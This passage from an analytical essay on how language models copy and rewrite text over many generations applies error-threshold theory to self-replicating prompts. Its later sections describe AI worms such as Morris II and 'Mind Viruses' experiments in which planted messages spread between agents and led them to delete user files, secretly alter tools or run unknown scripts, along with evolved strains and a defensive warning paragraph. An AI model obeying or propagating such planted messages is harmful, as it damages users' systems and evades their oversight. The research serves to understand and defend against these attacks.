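In the tests on real documents, the researchers gave small open models and commercial models the same items under one protocol, so the results can be compared. They also tried to improve the small models with fine-tuning and constrained decoding. Fine-tuning is further training, here on 658 to 2,250 examples of the task. Constrained decoding here means copying with the help of CopyGen, described in section four. The table shows the percentage of exact copies.

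| Model | Contracts | Articles | Code | Random keys | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 6 | 68 | 54 | 54 | 45 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16 | 77 | 80 | 67 | 60 |
| Ministral-8B | 19 | 41 | 96 | 43 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 33 | 80 | 66 | 81 | 65 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 42 | 80 | 91 | 78 | 73 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56 | 77 | 97 | 99 | 82 |
| Qwen3-8B with constrained decoding | 35 | 86 | 97 | 90 | 77 |
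| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 96 | 94 | 98 | 90 | 95 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned, with constrained decoding | 96 | 94 | 98 | 97 | 96 |

Larger models copied better on average. Within the Qwen family, going from four to eight billion parameters added 15 points, and moving from Qwen3-8B to the far larger DeepSeek V4 Pro added 22. Constrained decoding added 17 points to Qwen3-8B, and fine-tuning added 34. Size clearly did not solve the problem of copying errors, since DeepSeek scored the same as Qwen3-8B on the passages from articles, which were the items most like a prose prompt. With 145 items, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a modest real difference could have gone unnoticed.

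Fine-tuning raises scores partly by teaching a model to follow the task. Training on examples from the same kind of contract teaches it the required format and where a clause normally ends, which probably explains most of the jump from 16 to 96 per cent. Random keys test copying more directly. On these, fine-tuning raised Qwen3-4B only from 54 to 56 per cent, while constrained decoding raised it to 75 and the two together to 90. For Qwen3-8B, the two methods helped equally on the keys. Constrained decoding also helped with some kinds of document it had not been trained on. After training on contracts and code alone, it raised Qwen3-8B from 77 to 86 per cent on articles, but training on articles and code did not improve its copying of contracts.

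Among the openly available models that copied numbers into code, size was a poor predictor of accuracy. Given 100 numbers, the three-billion-parameter Llama copied all of them correctly 94.5 per cent of the time and gpt-oss-120b did so every time, while Mistral Large, with 123 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, with 236 billion, never did. The models also differ in age, training and purpose, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of any one factor.

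Wen and colleagues isolated the effect of size by giving their own models the same design, the same ratio of training data to parameters and the same fine-tuning on two-symbol strings. On strings twice as long as any in the fine-tuning data, accuracy was 15 per cent with 350 million parameters, 11 per cent with 730 million and 27 per cent with 1.4 billion. They then changed how the model represents position, giving each token a row and a column so that a copied line sits directly below its original. This raised accuracy to 69 per cent in the smallest model and 100 per cent in the largest. At four times the longest training length, the largest model scored 92 per cent with the new method and zero with the usual one. Their version of the method relies on a line break between the original and the copy, and it is not yet known whether it would improve copying in a full-sized commercial model.

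The commercial and openly available models in these tests all came out by mid-2026. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were tested only on strings and lists, so most of the evidence on how large models copy prose comes from DeepSeek V4 Pro. A newer model may well copy prose more accurately, but a more capable host may also be more likely to refuse to pass a text on. Haque and colleagues recommend leaving exact copying to ordinary software, as an agent does when it copies a prompt as a file.

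## What happens to text rewritten many times in a row

A lineage passes through many hosts, so its survival depends on how changes from copying add up over generations. Several research groups have studied this by feeding a model's output back to it, or to another model, as the next input. In the experiments below, no text includes an instruction to copy it and nothing favours one copy over another, so any direction in the changes comes from the models themselves.

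### Conversations that end in repetition

In 2024, Stenzel and colleagues ran a simple loop in which each reply became the next prompt. They started three small models, Qwen, TinyDolphin (1.1 billion parameters) and Mistral, from 15 random seeds each. They sampled tokens with a new seed at every step and kept only the first 1,000 tokens of each reply. Qwen reached regularly repeating text after a median of 13 steps and TinyDolphin after a median of 21. For Mistral they report 191 steps "on average", which suggests a mean. A few very long runs can raise a mean well above the median, so the gap between Mistral and the others may be smaller than it looks.

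The output of both small models lost nearly all trace of the starting text. In the published examples, which the researchers picked by hand, each model received a random string of letters and digits. TinyDolphin was soon generating thanks to itself for its willingness to help, and Qwen kept generating requests to itself for more details. Mistral, as section one described, went on swapping synonyms, so only the meaning of its text repeated.

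Pools of texts shared by several models took longer to settle, but adding a small model could speed this up by narrowing the pool to fewer languages or topics. One pool started with passages from the Declaration of Human Rights, and several hundred messages later the models were discussing a mistake in a web page's styling code.

These models were replying to a text, which gave them far more freedom than passing it on. Paraphrasing experiments come closer to what happens when a host rewords a message.

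### Wording soon settles

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* that when a model paraphrases a sentence repeatedly, the wording usually goes back and forth rather than moving ever farther from the original, even though a sentence has an enormous number of possible paraphrases. They had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences 15 times in a row. In one chain, GPT-4o-mini called the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate, "a safeguard" against a majority "dominating the minority". The next version used "a protection" and "overpowering", and the one after that returned to "safeguard" and "dominating".

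To measure this, they compared each version T_i with the one two steps earlier:

τ = 1 − average of d(T_i, T_{i−2})

Here d is the Levenshtein distance from section three, scaled between 0 and 1. A τ of 1 means the text alternates perfectly between two versions. On English sentences, Llama3-70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. The method contributed to these cycles by sampling ten paraphrases at each step and keeping the most probable. Picking one of the ten at random weakened the cycles.

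The text probably alternates between two versions because the model has to change it each time it paraphrases, and the previous version is always a good paraphrase of the current one. When the researchers also showed the model the previous version and required something different from both, the cycle lengthened from two steps to three.

If the model may leave the text unchanged, it can settle on a single version. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, asked GPT-5.5 to improve 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers ten times over, while preserving all claims and numbers. At temperature 0, the first revision changed about 6 per cent of the text and the tenth 0.03 per cent. Every abstract reached a version that the model returned unchanged, after 2.6 rounds on average. At the default temperature, the average edit followed the curve

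Δ_t ≈ 0.0585 · e^(−0.923t) + 0.007

so the part above a floor of 0.7 per cent shrank by about 60 per cent each round. At this temperature, 94 per cent of the abstracts came back unchanged at least once, but only 56 per cent did so in the last round. An unchanged copy was therefore no guarantee that the next one would be unchanged too.

These abstracts seem to have lost very little. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared the first and last versions of ten of them and judged the technical meaning intact in every case. This is weak evidence, because ten abstracts is a small sample and a model can miss minor errors in another model's text.

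When a model rewrites a text many times, longer texts are less likely to recur word for word. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026), four models rephrased the opening sentences of book summaries, film scripts and news articles 50 times. When the models always chose the most probable token, the chains soon entered short cycles, such as Qwen2.5-7B alternating between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". When GPT-4o-mini rephrased whole paragraphs with some random sampling, it seldom produced the same paragraph twice in 50 rounds, although individual sentences often recurred. A prompt of several sentences might behave the same way, with some sentences becoming stable while the whole keeps changing.

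Program code shows a similar pattern. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes an experiment in which code was repeatedly rewritten for readability. The structure changed a lot at first, and then successive versions became more and more alike. The paper also reports that, with some instructions, the code alternated between a few variants.

### Tone and length drift towards a model's habits

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, borrowed a method from research on human culture in which people pass a story along a line and researchers track how it changes. They started with 20 human-written texts and gave six models three tasks: to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it, or to continue it. For each combination of text, model and task, they ran five chains of 50 generations. Software scored every version for toxicity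 (rude or disrespectful language), positive tone, reading difficulty and length.

To see where a property was heading, they fitted a straight line that predicted its final value from its initial value:

final = I + s · initial

If the slope s is between −1 and 1, repeating the chain moves every text towards the same value, I / (1 − s), where I is the intercept. This value is called an attractor, and its strength is 1 − s. Suppose I is 300 characters and s is 0.4. The attractor is then 500 characters, with a strength of 0.6. A text of 1,000 characters would have 700 after one chain and 580 after a second. A slope of 1 with no intercept would mean that texts kept their initial length on average.

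Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor in this sense. Toxicity had the strongest attractor and fell close to zero within a few generations. Positive tone changed little under rephrasing but much more under the freer tasks. GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B shortened texts on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral lengthened them. The first generation was a poor predictor of later ones. In one comparison, Mistral's texts were less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one generation but much more toxic by the ninth.

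A prompt that relies on threats or insults would probably lose them early in such a chain. Its instructions might not survive either, because a text's content can change completely while its tone and length stay the same.

### Facts can keep disappearing

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) directly measured the content of texts translated into another language and back up to 100 times. It used 150 documents of 100 to 200 words from each of three collections, and its two main models were Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each version by checking what share of its individual claims the original supported.

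One chain repeatedly translated a story through Thai. In the original, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell from his lorry and wrote off a car worth £50,000. By the tenth round, a bus had been fined $50,000. By the hundredth, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after colliding with a rock. The number 50,000 survived but referred to something different each time, so checking only that it was still there would have missed the error.

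The loss depended heavily on which languages the text passed through. On news articles, the factual score fell about five times as steeply through Thai as through French. Chains that passed through French, Thai, Chinese and German in every round, with models chosen at random, scored 0.054 after ten rounds, or 50 translations. After 100 rounds they scored 0.04, only slightly lower because there was almost nothing left to lose.

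Rephrasing lost facts even without the added difficulties of translation. When models rephrased 30 news articles 100 times under an instruction to preserve the full meaning, the wording moved away from the original quickly. Facts disappeared more steadily, with no clear sign of levelling off by the end. Wu and colleagues' abstracts fared much better, but they were rewritten only ten times, by GPT-5.5, a far stronger model that was allowed to leave the text unchanged.

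Stronger models also damage documents when the work is harder. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on real documents from 52 fields, from accounting to music notation. They paired each edit with another that reversed it. For example, a model split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, and then a fresh session of the same model merged the files back into one. A perfect model would restore the document exactly. The researchers ran ten of these round trips in a row (20 edits) and wrote software for each field to compare the content with the original. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg did not lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowered it a lot.

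| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with at least one large failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

A large failure is a drop of at least ten points in one round trip. Such drops caused about 80 per cent of the damage, while many other round trips were nearly perfect. Errors therefore cluster, as they did in the copying tests of the previous section. Since 62 per cent of Gemini's runs had no large failure in ten round trips, the chance of avoiding one averaged about 95 per cent per round trip. If only large failures disabled a text, selection would keep it as long as it recruited about 5 per cent more hosts than its damaged variants.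 A single chain without selection would eventually fail.

The loss slowed but did not stop. GPT-5.4 kept 94.3 per cent in the first round trip. At that rate it would have kept 56 per cent after ten round trips and 5 per cent after 50, but it kept 71.5 per cent after ten and, in a separate longer test, 58.7 per cent after 50. Perhaps the loss slowed because the most fragile parts of a document break first. Laban and colleagues saw no plateau within 100 edits, and models were still introducing new errors when they repeated tasks they had already done.

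### How this differs from Eigen's errors

In Eigen's simplest model, an error turns a base into any of the other three with equal probability, so errors have no preferred direction. Similarity to the founder still levels off. Without selection, the expected share of bases that match the founder after t generations is

1/4 + 3/4 · (1 − 4u/3)^t

At an error rate of 0.01, 45 per cent of bases match the original after 100 generations and 25 per cent after 500. The share then stays at 25 per cent, because a random base matches the original one time in four. The sequence still changes by about one base in 100 every generation, and in the long run every possible sequence is equally likely.

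A flat similarity curve can therefore mean that a text has become stable or that it has lost all its original content. The size of successive edits distinguishes the two cases. In the GPT-5.5 experiment, the edits nearly vanished while the abstracts apparently kept their meaning. Random errors at a constant rate could not produce this pattern.

*On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (2026) models rewriting as a random process on all acceptable paraphrases of the same content, in which the next version depends only on the current one. The probabilities of moving between versions form a matrix. Its largest eigenvalue is 1, and each rewrite multiplies the influence of the first wording by about the second largest, λ₂. If λ₂ is 0.9, that influence halves about every 6.6 rewrites. If some paraphrases are hard to reach from others, λ₂ is closer to 1 and the influence lasts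 longer.

Eigen's errors follow the same mathematics, with λ₂ = 1 − 4u/3, the factor in the formula above. In both processes the starting point eventually stops affecting the result, but random errors lead to an even spread over all sequences, while rewriting leads to the texts the model tends to produce. According to *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), models of human transmission chains similarly predict that when each learner sees only the previous learner's output, the chain drifts towards what learners already expect.

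Wang and colleagues tested the strength of this pull by altering 5 per cent of the text after every paraphrase. Random changes at that rate would leave a 100-word text intact less than 1 per cent of the time. Yet replacing words with synonyms lowered τ only from 0.77 to 0.73. Inserting or deleting words lowered it to 0.66 and swapping words to 0.62, so damage to the structure was harder to undo. This pull may preserve a text without selection, if the text already has a form that its hosts favour.

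### What temperature, instructions and model size changed

Lower temperatures made texts settle sooner and closer to the original. In Mohamed and colleagues' French translation chains, Llama's factual score dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady at a temperature near zero, but it kept falling at temperature 1. Geng and colleagues found far fewer distinct sentences when the model always chose the most likely token. The alternation that Wang and colleagues observed persisted at higher temperatures until the output became nonsense.

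Perez and colleagues found that raising the temperature strengthened attractors when Llama3-8B rephrased or took inspiration from a text. This can be consistent with the finding that low temperatures help texts settle. At a low temperature, a text may settle close to the original, so its final tone and length still depend on where it started. At a higher temperature, it keeps changing and has more chance to reach the model's usual tone and length.

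Instructions mattered most when they changed how much freedom the model had. Attraction was strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it and weakest when they rephrased it. In translation, stricter prompts preserved more facts. Small differences between prompts mattered less. In tests by Geng and colleagues, two versions of a rephrasing prompt gave similar results. When Wang and colleagues used a more elaborate prompt that demanded varied grammar, τ fell from 0.80 to 0.67. Versions two steps apart then differed by 0.33, still only about half the 0.68 that they report for a direct paraphrase.

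None of these prompts called for a verbatim copy, but they suggest that asking for accuracy slows the loss. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), which examines how researchers simulate societies of language models, warns that telling agents to relay a message "as accurately as possible" may artificially inflate how much of its meaning survives. If so, experiments that use this instruction are a poor guide to agents that don't have it. Someone writing a self-replicating prompt, however, would want this effect.

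Larger and newer models generally preserved more. Llama3-70B had weaker attractors than Llama3-8B, and OpenAI's models improved on the document test from 14.7 (GPT-4o) to 71.5 (GPT-5.4) in 16 months. Newer models may do better still. Weak models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly kept it but introduced errors, which are harder for a reader to notice. Size alone did not determine whether a model's wording cycled. Llama3-70B alternated the least on English sentences, while Qwen2.5-72B, which is about the same size, alternated particularly strongly.

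Other conditions could matter as much as the choice of model. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens but 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. Removing irrelevant files from its context raised its score on the standard documents from 71.5 to 77.8. Giving it tools to read and write files and run code lowered the score to 68.3, partly because it often wrote files out directly instead of changing them with code.

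Documents with more repetition and a denser structure survived better, although the copying tests had the opposite result for repetitive strings. The documents also differed in many other ways, so the comparison does not show that redundancy protected them.

Mixing models had no consistent effect. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the two-step cycle persisted when they switched among four models, which suggests that the models tend to produce similar texts. In Mohamed and colleagues' rephrasing chains, those that mixed Llama and Mistral lost facts faster than those that used either model alone, and adding a third model, Gemma, sped up the loss further. In their translation chains, adding Gemma slowed the loss. A text passed between different models may therefore stay within a familiar range of wording and still lose its facts.

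## Self-replicating messages passed along chains of agents

A self-replicating prompt contains instructions for its host to spread it, and copies that are worse at getting hosts to do so reach fewer new ones. The texts in the rewriting chains of section six had no such instructions, and every copy went forward regardless of quality. *Mind Viruses*, by Papadopoulos and colleagues, followed self-replicating messages through chains of up to 20 hops. The study was not designed to test Eigen's theory, but it comes closer to testing it on prompts than any other experiment covered here.

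### The worms of 2024

Security researchers had built self-replicating prompts two years earlier. Morris II, by Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi, targeted email assistants that store incoming mail and look up old messages when drafting new ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that an assistant that retrieved a poisoned email could copy the prompt into its next outgoing message, along with private details from its context window. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi tested this on 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees. In one configuration, about one generated message in five compromised another assistant, so by the rule of thumb in section three, an infected assistant would have to send more than five messages for the worm to grow. They ran the test in a closed system, and the attack depended on software that stored and retrieved incoming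 mail automatically.

Lee and Tiwari (2024) introduced Prompt Infection, in which malicious prompts copy themselves between agents that work together and send each other messages. According to *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), neither Prompt Infection nor Morris II persisted from one session to the next, although a Morris II email stayed in the victim's mail store, where the assistant could find it again. That paper and *AgentWorm* (2026) both describe later worms that persist on the agents they infect. Papadopoulos and colleagues also used files to make their messages persist, and tracked the messages' content as well as their spread.

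### How the chain works

Each agent in the chain has its own isolated computer, where it can read and write files and run commands. The agent starts with an empty notebook, MEMORY.md, and a file of standing instructions, SOUL.md. Each time the agent wakes, the software inserts the text of SOUL.md into the system prompt, which the model reads before anything else. This setup imitates OpenClaw, a popular program for running autonomous agents. New agents usually start with OpenClaw's default SOUL.md, which gives basic guidance on acting independently and being careful with users' data, but they are free to rewrite it.

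An experiment begins with one agent whose SOUL.md contains only the self-replicating message. The software pairs this agent with N fresh agents in N separate conversations. Each agent has ten turns and may ignore the other. A language model then reads each conversation and any files the new agent has changed, and judges whether that agent is infected. The software discards the uninfected agents, wipes the conversations of the infected ones, and divides N more fresh agents evenly among them. With N = 10 and two infected agents, each would meet five new ones. The share of new agents infected at each hop estimates the infection probability p.

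Because only the files survive the wipe, host models typically write the message out twice per hop, once when the infected agent sends it and again when the new agent writes it into a file. For section three's near-verbatim prompt of 500 tokens, the chance of an intact copy falls from 95 per cent after one writing to 90 per cent after two. Estimates that assume a single copy per hop, like those in section five, therefore understate the loss by about half.

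Keeping N fixed prevents the number of agents from exploding, but it also lets weak messages survive. Suppose a message infects 30 per cent of the agents it meets and N is 20. The chance that it infects no agents at a given hop is less than one in 1,000, so it would reach hop 20 about 98 times in 100. In a network where each agent met only two others, each infected agent would infect 0.6 others on average, and the same message would die out. Reaching the end of the chain shows that a message can keep infecting agents, but not that it would spread in a real network.

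The researchers tried two benign ideologies, concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems, and four others: the supremacy of AI over humans and the dominance of China, Germany or the United States. They measured infection and belief separately. For infection they applied the looser rule from section three, which ignores whether the content has changed. To measure belief, they let the agent look through its files and then asked it questions that did not mention the message. In one question, a user planned to shut down a fleet of outdated AI agents and wanted tips for a smooth transition. A judge gave each answer 0 for no trace of the ideology, 1 for a mild trace and 2 for a clear one. One agent carrying the AI-welfare message declined to advise on the shutdown and scored 2.

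### Messages that spread without their content

The first messages came from the coding-team experiments mentioned in section one, where one seeded agent could write to five others repeatedly. This setup made it easy for a message to start spreading, because most hosts received it directly from the seeded agent. When the researchers let that agent reach only one colleague, who could then talk to the rest, adoption was low, and the messages usually failed at the second hop.

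In the chain, two of the six messages, about AI supremacy and German dominance, did not infect even the first new agent, apparently because the default SOUL.md made agents more wary. The whale message had trouble spreading beyond a few hops. The other three survived all ten hops, but their belief scores were low from the start and tended to fall. Agents kept these files and passed them on, but the files no longer did much to change their views.

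The researchers then had a language model revise the messages repeatedly, and kept the versions that best preserved both spread and belief over two hops. Some of the resulting messages kept most of their ideology for ten hops, but many others that had scored well over two hops lost it. These may have scored well because two hops was too short a test. An ideology that survives each hop with probability 0.98 survives two hops 96 per cent of the time and ten hops 82 per cent. If the probability is 0.9, the figures are 81 and 35 per cent. The search also scored each message by the best of three chains, and at either probability, the ideology would nearly always survive two hops in at least one of them.

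The infection rate held steady where the ideology faded. A message about AI welfare began as a call for agents to take a stand on the rights of AI systems and ended as a story about a line of minds that each chose to take the next one seriously. A message about AI supremacy began as a doctrine that humans should set goals and machines should decide how to reach them. Late in the chain, the agent carrying it described itself as resourceful and direct, mentioned a duty to preserve the framework, and offered to write some monitoring scripts.

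Papadopoulos and colleagues give two causes for the drift. The first is that agents were often reluctant to overwrite their SOUL.md, especially those running Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5. They merged the new message with their existing instructions, and the result leaned towards ordinary helpfulness. The words "resourceful" and "direct", for example, came from OpenClaw's default file. Since every fresh agent starts with that file, merging pushes the text in much the same direction at each hop. The second cause is that agents retold the message in their own words, as section four described, which also tended to shorten it.

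### A crossed threshold or unselected content

A lineage that keeps growing while it loses its original content appears to have passed Eigen's error threshold but not the extinction threshold. The ideological chains seem to fit the example of this in section two, where the diluted messages correspond to the variants that kept multiplying.

The error threshold, however, applies only to content that gives a sequence an advantage. Suppose a message with its full ideology infected 60 per cent of new agents and a diluted one infected 40 per cent. The superiority σ would be 1.5, and selection could keep the ideology if it survived more than two-thirds of hops. Below that, the diluted versions would take over and the average infection rate would fall from 60 per cent towards 40. The researchers saw no such decline, and report that the messages went on spreading "just as well" after their content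 had changed.

If the ideology made no difference to spreading, σ was 1 and there was no threshold to cross. The ideology would then decay like the unselected passage in section three. The belief scores alone cannot separate the two explanations, since both predict a decline. The steady infection rate suggests that the ideology was unselected, but the evidence is not strong. With 20 pairs per hop, each rate has a standard error of about 11 points, which could hide a small advantage.

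For the harmful ideologies, σ may have been below 1, as with the payload in section three that makes hosts suspicious. No harmful ideology spread in the chain when the hosts ran Claude Haiku 4.5.

Selection did maintain whatever made an agent write the message down and mention it to the next one. Agents whose files lacked that part dropped out of the chain, while those whose files lacked only the ideology stayed in. A lineage can therefore be safely below the error threshold for the part that spreads it and still lose everything else, including the part its author cared about.

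The judge's rule also determines which threshold applies to the lineage. In separate five-hop runs, the researchers counted an agent as infected only if its answers to the belief questions averaged at least 1. Copies that had lost the ideology therefore dropped out, so only the extinction threshold applied.

Researchers could settle the question by applying section three's test for σ to messages from hop 10 with and without their original ideology. Distinguishing a rate of 55 per cent from one of 45 per cent with 80 per cent reliability would take about 390 trials of each kind of message. Papadopoulos and colleagues made a similar comparison for other messages, described below, but not for the ideological ones.

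### What instructions to copy word for word changed

Many of the successful messages found by the search asked their hosts to reproduce all or part of the text exactly, a remedy the search's designers had not written in. Papadopoulos and colleagues compare these messages to quines.

The two main host models were Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini often replaced its whole SOUL.md with a long message when asked, so the full text entered the next session's system prompt. Haiku was less likely to change that file, and the messages that succeeded with it travelled in additional files, which agents created and shared word for word.

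The clearest results come from messages that asked for an action instead of promoting a belief. Of the four that were built, one had agents create a file advertising a cryptocurrency, and another had them secretly alter a programmer's tools to label every saved file. A third had them delete the user's files, and the fourth had them run an installation script from an unknown source. All four asked for verbatim copying, and agents left the text unchanged more often than not. The average infection rate dropped a little at the second hop, mostly because the text merged with the default instructions, and then stayed roughly constant.

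Here too, agents did not always act on the messages they carried. The researchers recorded separately how many agents performed the action exactly as specified. This share was lower for the installation script because some models read the script before running it. Those agents could still pass the message on, so selection in the chain required only the text describing the harmful act, not the act itself.

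Where an agent stored the message mattered a great deal. The table gives encounter outcomes for each type of spreader. The last column, calculated from the others, excludes encounters that failed because of the spreader, usually because it never brought up the message.

| Where the spreader kept the message | Share of infected agents | Infected the next agent | Spreader at fault | New agent at fault, for instance by refusing | Success when the spreader did its part |
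|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, message only | – | 61% | 1% | 38% | 62% |
| SOUL.md | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% | 71% |
| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% | 55% |

An agent that had saved the message in an ordinary file usually woke up and ignored it, since the text was not in its system prompt. A perfect copy in the wrong file was therefore effectively a badly damaged one, though comparing the wording would not have shown this. Eigen's formula can be applied roughly to these measured figures. If a message in SOUL.md is the master and one in another file is the variant, the master's superiority is 55/17, or about 3.2. Selection can then maintain the master as long as more than about 31 per cent of its copies go into SOUL.md. Since 88 per cent of infected agents had stored the message there, storage in SOUL.md was far from its error threshold. The calculation pools different messages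 and ignores copies that move back from an ordinary file to SOUL.md.

Infected agents after the first passed the message on in about 50 per cent of encounters on average, so each would need to meet more than two uninfected agents for infections to increase. In a lineage that survived only in ordinary files, each would need to meet about six.

The table also shows that the judge missed some of the damage, because it assessed the files before the agents acted on them. Among agents whose SOUL.md files the judge had found likely to make them spread the message, about a quarter failed to do so. Some got caught up in other work, and in other cases the message may have weakened when it was merged with the default instructions. The first agent, whose file contained only the message, failed in this way just 1 per cent of the time.

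Messages with the verbatim-copy instruction kept their content better, but they also differed from the others in length, subject and style, so it is harder to say how much the instruction itself contributed. Giving the same message to the same hosts with and without the instruction would isolate its effect. The better retention is consistent with the copying tests in section five.

### Twenty hops and a test with 50 trials

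To see whether the action messages evolved, the researchers ran each through 20 hops with 20 pairs per hop. They deleted every file except SOUL.md between sessions, which made the experiment more artificial but left a single text to compare. All four messages reached hop 20.

Similarity was scored as the share of six-unit runs in the new text that also occurred in the original. The file-deleting message and the one that altered programming tools stayed almost the same. Changed versions appeared but soon vanished, and most of the surviving copies at hop 20 were identical to the original. If changes had made no difference to spreading, keeping half the copies intact after 20 hops would require each hop to preserve the whole text at least 96.6 per cent of the time. For a text of 500 tokens, that would mean an error rate below about 0.00007 per token, counting both times the text is written at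 each hop. If selection was removing damaged copies, the true rate could be higher.

The other two messages changed. The installation message settled at a low similarity score, which the researchers attribute to hosts keeping only part of it. But a copy that had only lost text would still score 1 by this measure, so the surviving files must also have contained new or reworded material. The cryptocurrency message split into one group that had nothing left in common with the original wording and another that drifted away from it gradually.

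Some of the changes were ones a person might make to a chain letter. Hosts credited the message to a particular agent, signed it and added their names to a growing list, or softened its urgent tone. Some late versions of the cryptocurrency message told hosts that they were free to change it. This permission undoes a verbatim-copy instruction and raises the error rate, but versions containing it were still spreading at hop 20. Their exact wording was evidently not essential, and a large share of the changes must have been neutral in the sense used in section two.

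Papadopoulos and colleagues then grouped the messages from hop 20 into strains and tested each over a single hop with N = 50. They left out the message that altered programming tools because it had produced only one strain, which barely differed from the original. For the cryptocurrency and installation messages, some strains infected more agents than the original did. They conclude that selection can improve such messages even in an experiment this small.

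The conclusion combines two claims, that the strains were better and that selection made them so. Fifty trials test the first claim only roughly. If a strain infects 55 per cent of new agents, the standard error is 7 points. The difference between two such strains has a standard error of 10 points, so a gap under about 20 points could easily be chance. A strain would need a true rate of about 81 per cent to have a four-in-five chance of being detected as better than an original at 55 per cent. Picking the best of several strains also biases the result upward. If six strains all had a true rate of 55 per cent, the best of them would be expected to score about 64. However, the researchers measured the rates in new trials, so luck in reaching hop 20 did not raise a strain's score. A large gap would be convincing, and a second round of trials for the leading strain would remove most of the doubt.

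A difference in infection rates is not enough to support the claim about selection. Selection had enough time to work, since over 20 hops a strain that infects 60 per cent of agents when the others infect 50 per cent would grow from one in ten infected agents to about eight in ten, if chance did not remove it first. But with only about ten infected agents per hop, chance has a large effect. A change that makes no difference still has a one in ten chance of eventually taking over such a population, so a variant's disappearance or success does not by itself show that selection was involved.

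Models also do not mutate texts at random. A host that rewrites a message it has just found persuasive may improve it for the next host, which runs the same model. Each strain could then have become more infectious without competing against any other. The researchers also found evidence that the models that write these messages strongly influence them. The evolved messages were full of talk about resonance, protocols, consciousness and networks of nodes. To check whether selection had produced this vocabulary, the researchers asked the language model that had driven the search to write new messages without any evolution.

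| Theme | Freshly written messages | Evolved messages |
|---|---|---|
| Resonance, waves and echoes | 29% | 22% |
| Protocols | 85% | 93% |
| Consciousness and persistence | 96% | 99% |
| Invented technical language | 36% | 45% |
| Agents as nodes | 86% | 79% |
| A coming convergence | 50% | 14% |

Most of the themes were about as common before selection as after it, so they came mainly from the model's default tendencies. Removing these themes made the ideological messages spread less well on average, especially the harmful ones, so the themes probably help a little. Someone who saw only the evolved messages would have taken all six themes for adaptations, including the one that became rarer.

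A control without selection would make the 20-hop result easier to interpret. *Mutation Without Variation* used one for computer code, accepting every valid change in chains of 300 steps, so that any direction in the changes came from the model. For agents, the researchers could give every infected agent exactly one successor, repeating its conversation until one new agent took up the message, so that no strain could outbreed another. If the messages at hop 20 were still more infectious than the original, the hosts' rewriting would be responsible for the increase; otherwise, selection would be.

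### Hosts that refuse

Copying fidelity matters only if a host agrees to spread the message, and here the more capable models were less willing. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a larger model than Haiku, was immune to the action messages. Even when the researchers put a message into its own SOUL.md, the agent deleted it and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when its SOUL.md started out empty. Both models objected to self-replication itself, Sonnet so strongly that the researchers could not evolve even a harmless action message that it would pass on.

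The trend has exceptions. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to the action messages as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In the coding teams, GPT-5.4, Sonnet and Haiku all resisted the AI-supremacy message, while DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash adopted it. Haiku accepted benign ideologies and some harmful actions but no harmful ideologies. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that capability alone predicts resistance poorly, and the companies' safety training is a plausible reason for the differences between models of similar ability.

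The strongest protection was a single paragraph added to SOUL.md. It warned that some agents carried ideas designed to spread themselves and told the agent not to comply with requests to do something and pass it on. The action messages stopped spreading once this paragraph was added, and in many conversations the warned agent also persuaded the infected one to remove the message from its file. The researchers tried to evolve messages that could get past the warning, using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the host, but after 15 generations and more than 150 candidates, none had spread beyond one hop. In a few cases the new agent performed the action but refused to pass the message on, which also ended the lineage.

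That search tested one model and one method of writing messages, and the researchers caution that a technique for making a model ignore its system prompt might defeat the warning. They expect the defence to hold against messages like theirs, because agents stopped passing on messages that lacked a clear request to spread, and the warning described exactly the messages that had one. An instruction to copy the text verbatim has the same drawback, since it keeps the text intact but makes it easier to recognise as built to replicate. In the searches against resistant hosts, one version of the cryptocurrency message infected the next agent only about 5 per cent of the time when its request to spread was much subtler.

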